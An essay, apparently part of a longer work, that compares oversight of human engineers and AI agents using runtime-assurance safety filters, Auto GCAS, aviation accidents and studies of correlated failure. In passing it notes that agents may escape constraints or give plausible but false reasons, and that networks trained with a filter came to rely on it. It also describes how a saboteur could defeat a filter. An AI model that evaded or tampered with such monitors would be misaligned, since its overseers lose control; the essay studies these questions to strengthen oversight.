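Philosophers have debated whether it is fair or sensible to demand more of AI than of people, mostly when discussing transparency, or how far others can see why a decision was made. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to holding algorithms to a higher standard because the reasons people give for their decisions often misdescribe the mental processes behind them. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, recounts an experiment in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter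 secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely explained a choice they had not made.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's explanation should resemble the reasons people give each other, such as by listing the factors that counted most, and needn't expose the system's inner workings. More broadly, they argue that standards should depend on a decision's stakes, not on who or what makes it. Parole decisions call for continuing audits of performance, while certifying a system beforehand may be enough for ranking web pages. But they allow a stricter standard for AI where it could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would be little point in adopting a system that was no better.

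Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments on the other side. One, the argument from determination, starts from the fact that an algorithm's design determines its output. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, the Boeing 737 MAX crash that killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor sent a false reading, the system pushed the nose down. Preventing another crash requires knowing about this reliance on one sensor, so it isn't enough to say that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing, as we might say of a pilot who made a mistake. Engineers can inspect and change a design in a way that nobody can change a pilot's brain. People therefore have more responsibility for what algorithms do than for what other people do, and should ask more of algorithms.

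Their argument from proper black boxes concerns algorithms that have no reasons people could understand. An image classifier might recognise dogs by combining pixel values arithmetically in a way that matches no ordinary idea, such as "has four legs". An everyday explanation would then be an approximation that nobody could check, so only the technical design would be left to examine.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as AI systems, but disputes the premise that what is good enough in people is good enough in AI. He argues that the opacity of human thinking is stable, similar from person to person and comparatively safe, because human thinking evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, and their developers use different data and set different goals. A system could offer plausible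 reasons while following its instructions in a way that no person would choose. Hill doesn't consider a stricter standard for AI a double standard, because he would be just as wary of people who were that new and that varied.

Only part of this carries over to oversight, which concerns whether an action should go ahead, not how well someone can explain it. The claim of equal opacity does carry over, but it supports checking both sides. If neither the engineer's stated reasons nor the agent's are reliable, the checker should test the script itself. The option of testing also weakens the argument from black boxes, because a trial run works whether or not anyone understands how the agent wrote the script. In the debate on transparency, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct serves most of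 transparency's aims better than transparency does.

The argument from determination is a good reason to add a check on an agent's design before the company deploys it, since fixing one fault in the design can prevent many bad scripts. It doesn't justify approving the engineer's bad script on Monday.

Hill's argument applies best here because it is about risk. In terms of the threshold, his point is that an AI system's base rate is uncertain and may change with the next version of the model. That supports watching a new agent more closely and measuring again after each update. His confidence in people is harder to apply to oversight inside a company. He is thinking mainly of disasters that no person would choose, such as turning the universe into paper clips, and also of new and hidden forms of discrimination. Company oversight is often about theft and sabotage, which people commit quite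 regularly. For example, the person who planted the XZ backdoor had behaved like a model colleague for two years.

Peters offers another reason to trust people more. People who give reasons for a decision often adjust what they do afterwards to fit those reasons, but the separate programs that explain an AI system's decisions don't adjust its behavior this way. So an engineer's promise to restore a backup first is some evidence that she will. An agent that writes its own plan before acting is a different case from the programs Peters discussed, but Reed and colleagues warn that a language model's account of its reasoning has no necessary connection with the truth.

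Günther and Kasirzadeh mention privacy only in a footnote, but it matters a good deal for oversight. People have a right to privacy that machines lack, so the same monitoring can be acceptable for an agent and intrusive for an engineer. The agent's records will still contain things people have told it, so monitoring the agent can also affect their privacy.

### Reasons to watch one side more closely

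The usual reasons for watching AI more closely are its speed, the volume of its work, the risk that copies of one system fail together, and the difficulty of deterring it with punishment. Speed is a weak reason to treat AI and people differently. An AI agent can do great damage before anyone reacts, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed, but an engineer's script runs just as fast once she starts it. Fast, irreversible actions therefore need a check before they run, whether a person or an AI system takes them.

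Volume is a better reason to treat AI systems differently. Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that a single algorithm can make decisions about millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that a bigger impact means higher stakes, which should raise the standard for anyone. This reply is convincing for one decision with wide effects, but less so for 100,000 small actions a day, none of which has high stakes on its own. In that case the agent's whole workload matters, and a checker that judges one action at a time won't take that into account.

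Human engineers and AI agents can have the same error rate but pose very different risks, because copies of an agent can fail together. Suppose 100 shops each need a clean-up script, and any author has a 1 per cent chance of assuming that one address means one customer. If 100 engineers write the scripts independently, the expected number of bad scripts is one, and the chance that all 100 are bad is practically zero. If 100 copies of one agent write them, and the copies either all share the flaw or all lack it, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that every shop loses customer records on the same day.

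Reed and colleagues cite a similar concern from the Mills Review, a 2026 report published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. A change in a model that many firms use can affect all of them at once, and no single firm may notice until the harm has spread across the industry. Engineers are probably much more independent of one another than copies of an agent are, but the difference is one of degree. Engineers read the same manuals and copy the same code, and copies of an agent may behave differently when they get different instructions.

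An engineer who deletes customer data may lose her job, but the threat of dismissal does not deter an AI agent in a comparable way. Zerilli and colleagues answer that punishment exists to counteract bad motives, which machines lack. Their argument fits a program that scores loan applications better than an agent pursuing a goal. Reed and colleagues warn that such an agent may put its user's aims above other people's interests, or escape constraints that stand in its way.

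Deterrence works by making harmful actions rarer, so a measured base rate already reflects it. A company that lowered its threshold because of the agent's high base rate, and then lowered it again because agents don't fear punishment, would count weak deterrence twice. Weak deterrence matters most for a new agent, before anyone has measured how often it takes harmful actions.

People deserve extra scrutiny mainly because of what they can do. In Reed and colleagues' account, the human user alone chooses the goal and leaves the means to the agent. At the retailer, people decide what the agent is for and which systems it can reach, and some of them can rewrite the standard or switch off the monitor. In the invented example, the remaining risk would be equal on both sides if the average missed human action did 1,000 times as much damage as the average missed agent action. That ratio is high,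 but someone who destroys the backups could well do 1,000 times the damage of an agent that merges two accounts.

People can also act outside the monitored system. An engineer can carry a disk out of the building or settle something with a contractor by phone, whereas an agent acts through tools whose use the company can usually record. The human base rate of one in 10,000 may therefore be too low, because it omits anything people do away from a monitored computer. Lowering the threshold for what people type wouldn't catch those actions. The company would have to extend the checker to more of what people do, starting with the changes they make to the agent's permissions and the monitor's settings.

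## Safety filters that ignore who is at the controls

A monitor that scores actions for suspicion may be more accurate for some actors than for others. With moving machines, a checker can sometimes calculate where a command will lead instead of judging how suspicious it is. If following a command would leave an aircraft unable to turn away from a mountain, the command is dangerous, whatever the pilot's record or intentions.

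In what engineers call runtime assurance, a safety filter, a program simple enough to verify, sits between the controller and the vehicle. It passes safe commands and changes or replaces any that would take the vehicle outside a safe region. The controller can be a human operator, conventional software or a neural network, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the filter's construction does not depend on which. Its inputs are the vehicle's state (position, speed and so on) and the requested command. They don't include who made the request, so the filter applies the same test to humans and AI systems.

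Much of the current interest is in neural networks. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, note that showing an autonomous controller to be safe by traditional testing may take hundreds of billions of hours. Engineers can instead verify a filter, and they needn't repeat that work whenever the controller changes. This partly answers Hill's worry that AI systems change quickly, because the filter still prevents the dangers it covers even if an update makes the controller worse at its job. In the tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues still treat the filter as extra protection and expect engineers to have some confidence in the controller as well.

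### States with a way out

The standard consists of conditions on the vehicle's state x, each written φ(x) ≥ 0. If two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, φ(x) is the distance between them minus 30. The states that meet every condition make up the constraint set.

The filter keeps the vehicle in the safe set, the part of the constraint set from which the vehicle can go on meeting the conditions indefinitely, given its brakes, its engine and the laws of motion. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so it is still in the constraint set, but it is outside the safe set because no driver can now prevent the crash. A backup controller is a simple routine, such as braking as hard as possible, that keeps the vehicle inside the safe set once it is there.

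In the switching design, known as Simplex, the filter predicts the state that the requested command would produce a moment later. If that state is in the safe set, the filter sends the requested command. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command.

A vehicle that starts in the safe set provably stays there, whatever requests arrive. The filter passes a request only after testing that the result stays in the set, and otherwise the backup controller takes over, which by definition keeps the vehicle there. This holds for a skilled pilot, a badly trained network or someone pressing buttons at random, and the proof needs no estimate of how often any of them makes mistakes. But the proof applies to a model of the vehicle. If the brakes are worn or a sensor is wrong, the real vehicle can leave the safe set.

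Engineers can map the safe set of a simple vehicle in advance. For a complicated one this may be impractical, so the filter simulates the backup manoeuvre while the vehicle is moving and checks that it breaks no condition and ends in a state known to be safe. A car can end the manoeuvre by standing still, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, so it might end by flying in an unobstructed circle.

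### Braking for an obstacle

A car is travelling at a steady 20 m/s towards an obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and every command takes half a second to reach the wheels. The car covers 10 m during the delay. Braking from speed v at rate b takes a distance of v²/(2b), here 400/10 = 40 m. The safety filter must therefore send the brake command while the car is at least 50 m from the obstacle, whether a person or an AI system is driving.

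With 80 m left, the driver asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s². The switching filter checks requests every tenth of a second, so it calculates the distance the car would need to accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brake fully. That distance is about 53 m: 10 m for the delay, 2 m while accelerating and 41 m to stop from the slightly higher speed. The car has 80 m, so the filter passes the request. If the driver keeps asking, the filter intervenes one second later, with about 60 m left, because the car will soon reach 22 m/s and need more room to stop.

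At 50 m and a steady 20 m/s, the filter rejects the same request and applies full braking, and the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle. (A real filter would add a buffer.) The filter would also reject a request to hold the speed steady, because in even a tenth of a second the car would travel another 2 m and could no longer stop in time. It would respond the same way if a neural network sent these requests.

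Switching can be abrupt. Passengers notice it, and the filter may flick back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out parts. The alternative is a filter that looks for the permitted command closest to the one requested, by solving this problem at every step:

u* = arg min ‖u − r‖² over all u in U, subject to aᵢ(x)u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Here r is the requested command, u is any candidate command, and U is the set of commands that the vehicle can physically carry out. ‖u − r‖² is the squared distance between the candidate and the request, which is (u − r)² when the command is a single number. "Arg min" means the candidate that makes this distance smallest, and the filter sends that candidate as u*. N is the number of safety constraints, and i labels them. The filter calculates aᵢ(x) and bᵢ(x) from the state x, using its model of the vehicle. When a command has several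 parts, such as pitch, roll and speed, aᵢ(x) contains one number for each part.

The constraints come from a safety margin, h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues use for their aircraft, the margin may shrink only more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero it must not shrink at all. In a simple form of this rule, h must not fall faster than αh per second, where α is a number the designer picks.

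For the car, h is the gap to the obstacle minus the braking distance, both measured when the command takes effect. The gap shrinks by v metres a second, and an acceleration of u lengthens the braking distance by vu/5 metres a second. With α set to 1 and v at 20 m/s, the constraint is −4u + (h − 20) ≥ 0, so a is −4, b is h − 20, and the car may accelerate by at most (h − 20)/4. If the car is 80 m from the obstacle, the gap will be 70 m when the command takes effect, and h is 30. The limit is then 2.5 m/s², so the filter passes the request for 2 m/s² unchanged. At 50 m, h is zero and the limit is −5 m/s², which is full braking. While h is zero or above, the constraint never requires harder braking than the car can deliver. Without that property, the problem could have no solution at the moment the car needed to brake.

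The table shows what each filter sends when a car arriving at a steady 20 m/s asks for +2 m/s².

| Distance to obstacle | Switching filter sends | Optimising filter sends |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 70 m | +2 m/s² | 0 |
| 60 m | +2 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The optimising design is minimally invasive, as the tutorial says, in that it changes each command no more than the constraints require. But with this α it starts intervening at 78 m, about 25 m before the switching filter would reject the same command in a car travelling at 20 m/s. With a larger α, it intervenes later and brakes harder. Somebody has to choose between frequent small corrections and rare large ones, and people and neural networks may differ in which they tolerate better.

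### A filter that overrides pilots

The best-known safety filter in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), checks human pilots. It is software on US fighter aircraft that takes control when the pilot is about to hit the ground. Pilots fly into the ground when they faint under high acceleration, lose their sense of which way is up, fixate on a target or have too much to do. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, ground collisions account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

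Auto GCAS is a switching filter that simulates its backup manoeuvre in flight. It uses the aircraft's position and performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict the path the aircraft would take if it began the recovery now. When that path, with a buffer, would touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It hands back control once the aircraft is clear. The engineers chose one fixed manoeuvre over a tailored one partly because pilots learn the same manoeuvre, which helped them trust it.

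The tutorial describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger in time and radioed him three times to recover, but could not move the unconscious student's controls. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

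The system waits until an attentive pilot would already have acted. To find that point, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The tests led to a limit of 1.5 seconds, which means engineers do not count a recovery as a nuisance if starting it 1.5 seconds later would have been too late to clear the ground.

The system waits before intervening because its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. False alarms matter less for a lift door, which wastes only a few seconds when it reopens for no reason, so its designers can accept many more of them to avoid a miss.

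The delay also makes the prediction more informative. If an alert pilot would have pulled up by now and this one hasn't, something is probably wrong with the pilot. That inference depends on how people fly. A neural network might fly closer to the ground than any human would find comfortable and still be in full control, so Auto GCAS could interrupt it too often with the same 1.5-second timing. The system could also intervene later than it needs to, because a network doesn't get annoyed by interruptions. Auto GCAS doesn't use the identity of whoever is flying, but its timing is based on human pilots.

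Hobbs and Li's AFRL paper *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL and NASA, gives the same numbers. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, presumably an older count. These counts cover only F-16s, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the system also saved three F-22s. The total across all aircraft is therefore probably higher, especially since the Air Force was still expanding the system in 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

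Calling an incident a "save" means judging what would have happened without the system. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two incidents in 2020 the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft. They might conceivably have woken in time without the system, but it engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other, and at the rate the student's aircraft fell in 2016, even a 4,000-foot fall would have taken less than five seconds. The counts of saves seem believable to me as a rough measure, and they are good evidence that a filter can rescue people from their own errors, but they don't show how it would perform with an AI system in control.

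### Learned controllers behind the filter

The evidence for the other half of the claim comes mostly from simulations and test flights. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks that steer satellites around another spacecraft to inspect it. The program's filter enforces 14 constraints at once, covering motion, power, temperature and the position of nearby objects. It mainly uses the optimising design, with a switching filter for limits that do not fit that form, such as fuel use.

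The project also found that networks trained with the filter came to depend on it unless the training penalised them each time the filter intervened. Without the penalty, they let the filter take over in risky states instead of learning to behave safely themselves, which is a problem if the filter fails or someone turns it off. Pilots might come to rely on Auto GCAS in the same way, though an experiment on networks can't show that they do.

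In this project, the human operator instead chooses which network to use, sets the filter's limits, and can send scripted commands that override the autonomous control. The researchers left studies of the operators to future work.

Recent flight tests divide the work in a similar way. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that an AI agent flew the X-62, a modified F-16, through 27 intercepts in eight flights. A parallel experiment used another agent to evaluate updated constraints that keep such agents within limits set by the operator. In the VENOM programme, AI agents began flying other modified F-16s in July 2026. AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* says the pilots on board monitor the agents. Pilots and agents can both fly these aircraft, so the aircraft would be well suited to comparing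 the two behind one filter, with the same limits and a count of its interventions for each.

Certification has also begun with machines. The standards body ASTM publishes F3269, a standard practice for bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. Hobbs and Li describe its 2017 and 2021 versions as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. According to their tutorial, the standard grew out of the switching design and allows several recovery routines at once, such as one for avoiding the ground and one for avoiding other aircraft. The second version also opens the way to other kinds of filter. Because the standard covers unmanned aircraft, it gives regulators a way to accept an unverified controller but does not require a fighter pilot to fly behind the same filter.

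### Where the symmetry breaks

Hobbs and colleagues analyze a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, in enough detail to trace each command. In the test, a neural network flies an aircraft into formation behind a lead aircraft flown by a human pilot. A filter keeps the network's aircraft away from the lead and inside the permitted airspace. A safety pilot sits on board, ready to take over.

The network's commands go through the filter to a selector, which decides which commands reach the aircraft. The pilot's commands go straight to the selector. The filter therefore corrects the network when it steers too close to the lead, but not a pilot who has taken control and steers the same way. As with the retailer's Monday and Tuesday scripts, the same action is treated differently depending on who took it.

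A separate monitor tracks the aircraft's speed, angles and structural loads, but it responds to a violation by handing control to the pilot, which doesn't help when the pilot is already flying. The pilot and the test engineer can also adjust the filter or switch it off, and if it fails, control passes automatically to the pilot. Have Leash therefore oversees only the AI, even though its filter could check either the AI or the pilot.

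There are sensible reasons for this. The test is meant to show whether a new filter works, and a pilot whose commands had to pass through a faulty filter could not rescue the aircraft. The test would also take place by day, in good weather and above a minimum height. But it relies on the pilot as the last line of defence, and the analysis itself lists a distracted, overloaded or unconscious pilot among the conditions that could lead to an accident. The Air Force installed Auto GCAS for those same conditions, and its design treats the pilot as the part most likely to fail.

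Whether a filter should also check the pilot's commands depends on which of the two is more likely to be wrong. Trusting the pilot over an untried filter is reasonable. After years of service with very few false recoveries, the case for filtering the pilot's commands is stronger, and Auto GCAS shows that pilots will accept such a filter. A later version of Have Leash could send both the pilot's and the AI's commands through the filter and let the pilot bypass it only after a fault or by a deliberate, recorded decision.

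Even with Auto GCAS, power isn't fully symmetric, because the person it checks can interrupt it, reduce its safety buffer for low flying, or turn it off. According to the tutorial, the off switch helped pilots trust the system. An unconscious pilot can't reach the switch, so it takes away little protection in the cases that matter most, but it would greatly weaken protection against someone who meant to crash. The retailer's monitor has the same problem, because the engineer can disable it, and the threat of deliberate harm is a main reason for having that monitor.

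### Standards that sensors cannot measure

A safety filter needs a standard that can be written as a condition on physical state, and a model that predicts how each command will change that state. Even in flying, such a standard isn't always available. The Have Leash analysis lists "soft" constraints, such as staying out of the lead aircraft's turbulent wake. Crossing the wake quickly may be harmless while lingering in it is not, so the filter leaves wake avoidance to the pilot. Conditions can also conflict. An aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace may be able to avoid only one of the two, so someone must decide beforehand which matters more.

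Fraud is harder to prevent this way. A filter could cap the amount of money that leaves an account in an hour, much like the hold on large transfers that might have limited the Binance theft. But below the cap, a fraudulent payment can look exactly like an honest one, because the difference is whether the invoice is genuine or the customer agreed, which no sensor measures. A filter can also miss bad judgement, since an aircraft can stay within every limit while flying to the wrong airport. A saboteur who knows the limits can stay within them too, or can tamper with the terrain map or sensors that the filter relies on. If the filter is shared, such tampering makes it fail for both people and AI systems.

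One part of the method, the rule against steps that leave no way to recover, does carry over to offices and software. The retailer's requirement for a recently tested backup and Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions both work roughly like a backup controller. But they only protect against harm that someone can undo. Once an engineer or an agent has sent the customer list to an outsider, no later command can retrieve it, and whether to allow the message depends on who the recipient is and why they want the list.

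## Whether the checker is independent: evidence from aviation

When no sensor can show whether an action is safe, a person or a program has to judge it, and that judgement adds little if the checker makes the same mistake as the actor. Symmetric oversight therefore requires an independent checker, and a checker can be independent in three ways. It has separate information if it doesn't rely on data that the actor supplied. It has separate interests if it gains nothing by passing a harmful action. It has a separate way of failing if it tends to miss different errors from those that the actor or another checker misses.

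A checker can be independent in one sense and not in another. Suppose a colleague of the retailer's engineer runs the trial on the customer database herself, but both get a bonus if the clean-up finishes by Friday. She has her own information but shares the engineer's interest in finishing on time. An outside auditor has no stake in the bonus but may share the engineer's mistaken belief about addresses.

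### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers examine the same work and each misses a share q of the errors. The correlation r between their misses is 0 when a miss by one says nothing about the other, and 1 when they miss exactly the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is

q² + r·q(1−q)

The formula can be read as describing a second checker who copies the first on a share r of the errors and judges the rest independently. Both miss a share q of the errors where she copies and q² of the others, so the total share that both miss is r·q + (1−r)·q², which rearranges to the formula.

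| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.21% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |

With q at 20 per cent, the second checker catches four-fifths of what the first one missed if their misses are uncorrelated, but only two-fifths if the correlation is 0.5. Correlation increases joint misses by a larger factor when the checkers are good. For two checkers who each miss 1 per cent, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 multiplies joint misses by about 50, so anyone who assumed independence would badly underestimate the risk.

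### Two pilots and a flight recorder

On an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot compares the aircraft's height, speed and course with the plan, and speaks up when they differ. She does this whether her colleague or the autopilot is flying, so airlines already practise something close to symmetric oversight. She is only partly independent. Her instruments generally draw on different sensors from her colleague's, but she has learned the same procedures and hears the same instructions, and she may hesitate to correct a captain.

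In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a study of 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which crew errors played a part. It found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31 of them. The captain was flying in about four-fifths of the accidents, which left the junior pilot to do the challenging. The study shows that having a qualified second pilot doesn't guarantee adequate checking. It can't show how often monitoring works, because a flight on which the second pilot catches the error rarely becomes an accident.

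Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during long stretches of cruise while the other flies, according to *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). The manufacturers base their case on the high level of automation in modern cockpits. But if the autopilot flies and other automation takes over some of the monitoring, the checker may not be independent, because the two pieces of software may share sensors or a designer's assumptions.

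After a flight, flight data monitoring software compares the recorded speed, height, bank angle and other measurements with set limits, such as a maximum rate of descent close to the runway. The same limits apply whether a pilot or the autopilot was flying, but the remedy for a breach may differ. An airline might retrain a pilot in one case and change its instructions for using the autopilot in the other.

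Pilots would have good reason to resist a recorder that could get them fired, so it matters who may see the data. European rules require airlines to run such a programme for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes. The programme must not be punitive, and it must include safeguards for the people whose flying it records. In the United States the programmes are voluntary, and the regulator generally may not use the data to penalise an airline or its crew, except for crimes and deliberate acts. Within an airline, usually only a few people can link a flight to names, and the phone call is often made by a pilot whom colleagues trust.

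Airlines tend to judge these programmes by whether breaches become rarer after changes to training or procedures. A fall in breaches is encouraging but weak evidence, because an airline that records every flight has no unmonitored flights for comparison. Crews may also learn to stay just inside the limits. The practice shows that one standard for pilots and automation can be applied on a large scale, but not that it prevents accidents.

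### Automation that trusted one sensor

The Lion Air 737 MAX crash of October 2018 also involved a lack of separate information. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) says that the official Indonesian report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), includes the reliance of the stability system, MCAS, on one sensor among its nine contributing factors. The sensor's vane measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had a second sensor on the other side of its nose, but MCAS didn't use it.

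Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The official Ethiopian report, excerpted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, lists repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading as the most probable cause, and the reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor. The NTSB disputes parts of this report and says the sensor failed because a foreign object, most likely a bird, broke its vane off. This disagreement hardly matters for the design of a check, because MCAS had no other reading to compare with the sensor's, whatever damaged it.

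Boeing's remedy was to make MCAS compare both sensors, as World of Aviation reported in October 2019. Disagreement between the two readings is enough reason for the system not to act, even though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

The pilots were checkers too, and they had information that MCAS lacked, since they could see and feel the nose dropping. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals that Lion Air's pilots used, so they had to work out what was happening while trying to keep the nose up. According to the NTSB, Boeing had explained the system to all operators four months before the Ethiopian crash. Even so, a crew close to the ground with several alarms sounding had very little time to use the explanation.

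These accidents are evidence about automation, but the lesson also applies to checks on people. If the retailer's checker reads only a summary of the trial run written by whoever proposed the script, it is in the same position as MCAS. The checker needs to run the trial itself or at least read the raw results.

### A pilot alone behind a locked door

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, reconstructs what followed. Within half a minute of the door closing, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. About four minutes later, someone pressed the buzzer to request entry. The recorder then picked up knocks and violent blows on the door, while controllers called repeatedly by radio. The co-pilot did not open the door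 or respond to anyone. Just over ten minutes after he changed the setting, the aircraft hit a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board.

The autopilot met its own standard because it followed the instruction it had. A ground-proximity system sounded an alarm for the last 25 seconds, but unlike Auto GCAS it could only warn, and the only person able to respond had caused the descent deliberately.

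The co-pilot had rehearsed the descent that morning on the outbound flight, when he was also alone in the cockpit. The BEA found from the recorders that he had briefly selected 100 feet several times. Controllers had already told the crew to descend, so the flight path looked normal. Flight data monitoring that checks the path against limits would probably have flagged nothing, and the aircraft took off again about an hour after landing, which left little time for any review.

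The checks on the co-pilot's health failed mainly because they depended on him, and he had a strong interest in passing. Doctors had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks earlier and given him sick notes, but the aviation system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. Losing his licence would have cost him about €60,000 and his income, and ended the career he wanted. The illness may also have damaged his judgement. His colleagues had no motive to hide it, but none of them noticed he was ill, although he had flown on 35 days in the previous three months. The BEA points out that two pilots may fly together only a few times, and that pilots are not normally able to recognise mental illness unless the signs are obvious.

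The locked door was a check in one direction only. The BEA wrote that "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." Regulators had required reinforced doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they assumed the threat came from the cabin.

Three days after the crash, the European aviation regulator, EASA, recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times, so a member of the cabin crew would come in whenever a pilot left. The BEA said that the second person could open the door, and that having someone else present might interrupt the narrowed thinking of a pilot about to kill himself. But it also noted that pilots had previously crashed aircraft deliberately with another pilot beside them, and warned that the rule brought one more person into the cockpit who might be a threat.

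The people affected by the recommendation mostly disliked it. EASA asked for opinions in early 2016 and received 3,784 responses, 86 per cent of them from individual pilots. So that pilots' answers would not dominate the results, EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) also analyses a weighted sample of 268, including every airline, national authority and trade association that replied. In that sample, 165 respondents said the measure was not effective and appropriate, 81 said it was, and 22 had no opinion. These are the opinions of people who chose to answer, and EASA urged caution in interpreting them. In July 2016 EASA left the decision to each airline, subject to a risk assessment.

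German airlines dropped the two-person cockpit rule in 2017. Their association said the rule didn't increase security and created other risks, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). One was the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door" (Associated Press, 2017), which would give an attacker in the cabin more chances. The airline SWISS also complained that the door was opened more often and for longer, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss airline stops two-person cockpit rule*. Australia's regulator followed in 2018. Flight Safety Foundation's *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of “Two in the Cockpit” Practice* lists its other reasons, including that the second person might distract the pilot, knock a switch, or be missing from the cabin when passengers needed help. According to the Australian risk assessments, the second person could help if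 the remaining pilot fell ill, but the new risks outweighed this benefit.

In May 2026 the European regulator changed its position again. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) recommends having two people in the cockpit at all times as the preferred approach. This is still not mandatory, and an airline can depart from it by demonstrating an equivalent level of safety. The main reason for the change this time is the risk that a pilot suddenly falls ill while alone. In 2024, for example, a Lufthansa flight continued with only an incapacitated pilot in the cockpit. EASA also says that experience in the United States, China, Japan and at some European airlines has not shown that the rule's own risks outweigh the risk it addresses.

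Crashes are far too rare to settle this by counting them, and both the relaxation and the reversal rest on experience and judgement. But part of the disagreement disappears once the threat is specified. If a pilot faints, the second person only has to notice, open the door and call for help. If a pilot means to crash, the second person has to recognise a harmful setting on a panel they haven't trained to use, and then act. A flight attendant has separate interests from such a pilot, since she wants to get home, but without the knowledge to read the controls she can watch him and do little to check him. The same limit applies to a manager who sits beside the retailer's engineer but can't read the script.

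### Programs and models that fail together

Even a checker with its own information and nothing to gain can miss what the actor missed, because both find the same things difficult. Programmers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which several people separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If versions failed independently, two that each failed once in 1,000 runs would fail together once in a million runs.

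In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a direct test of that assumption. Students at two American universities, who were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The experimenters then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

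The versions were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Two of the programs make the point more sharply than the totals. One, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and another, from California, failed 936 times. Chance would make them fail together on less than one test in the million. They failed together on 323, so there was no test on which the Virginia program was wrong and the Californian one right. (Comparing them might still have raised an alarm, if they gave different wrong answers.)

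The programmers had not copied from one another, yet about half of all the faults turned up in more than one version of the program. When deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not at the program's limited precision. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the shared mistakes.

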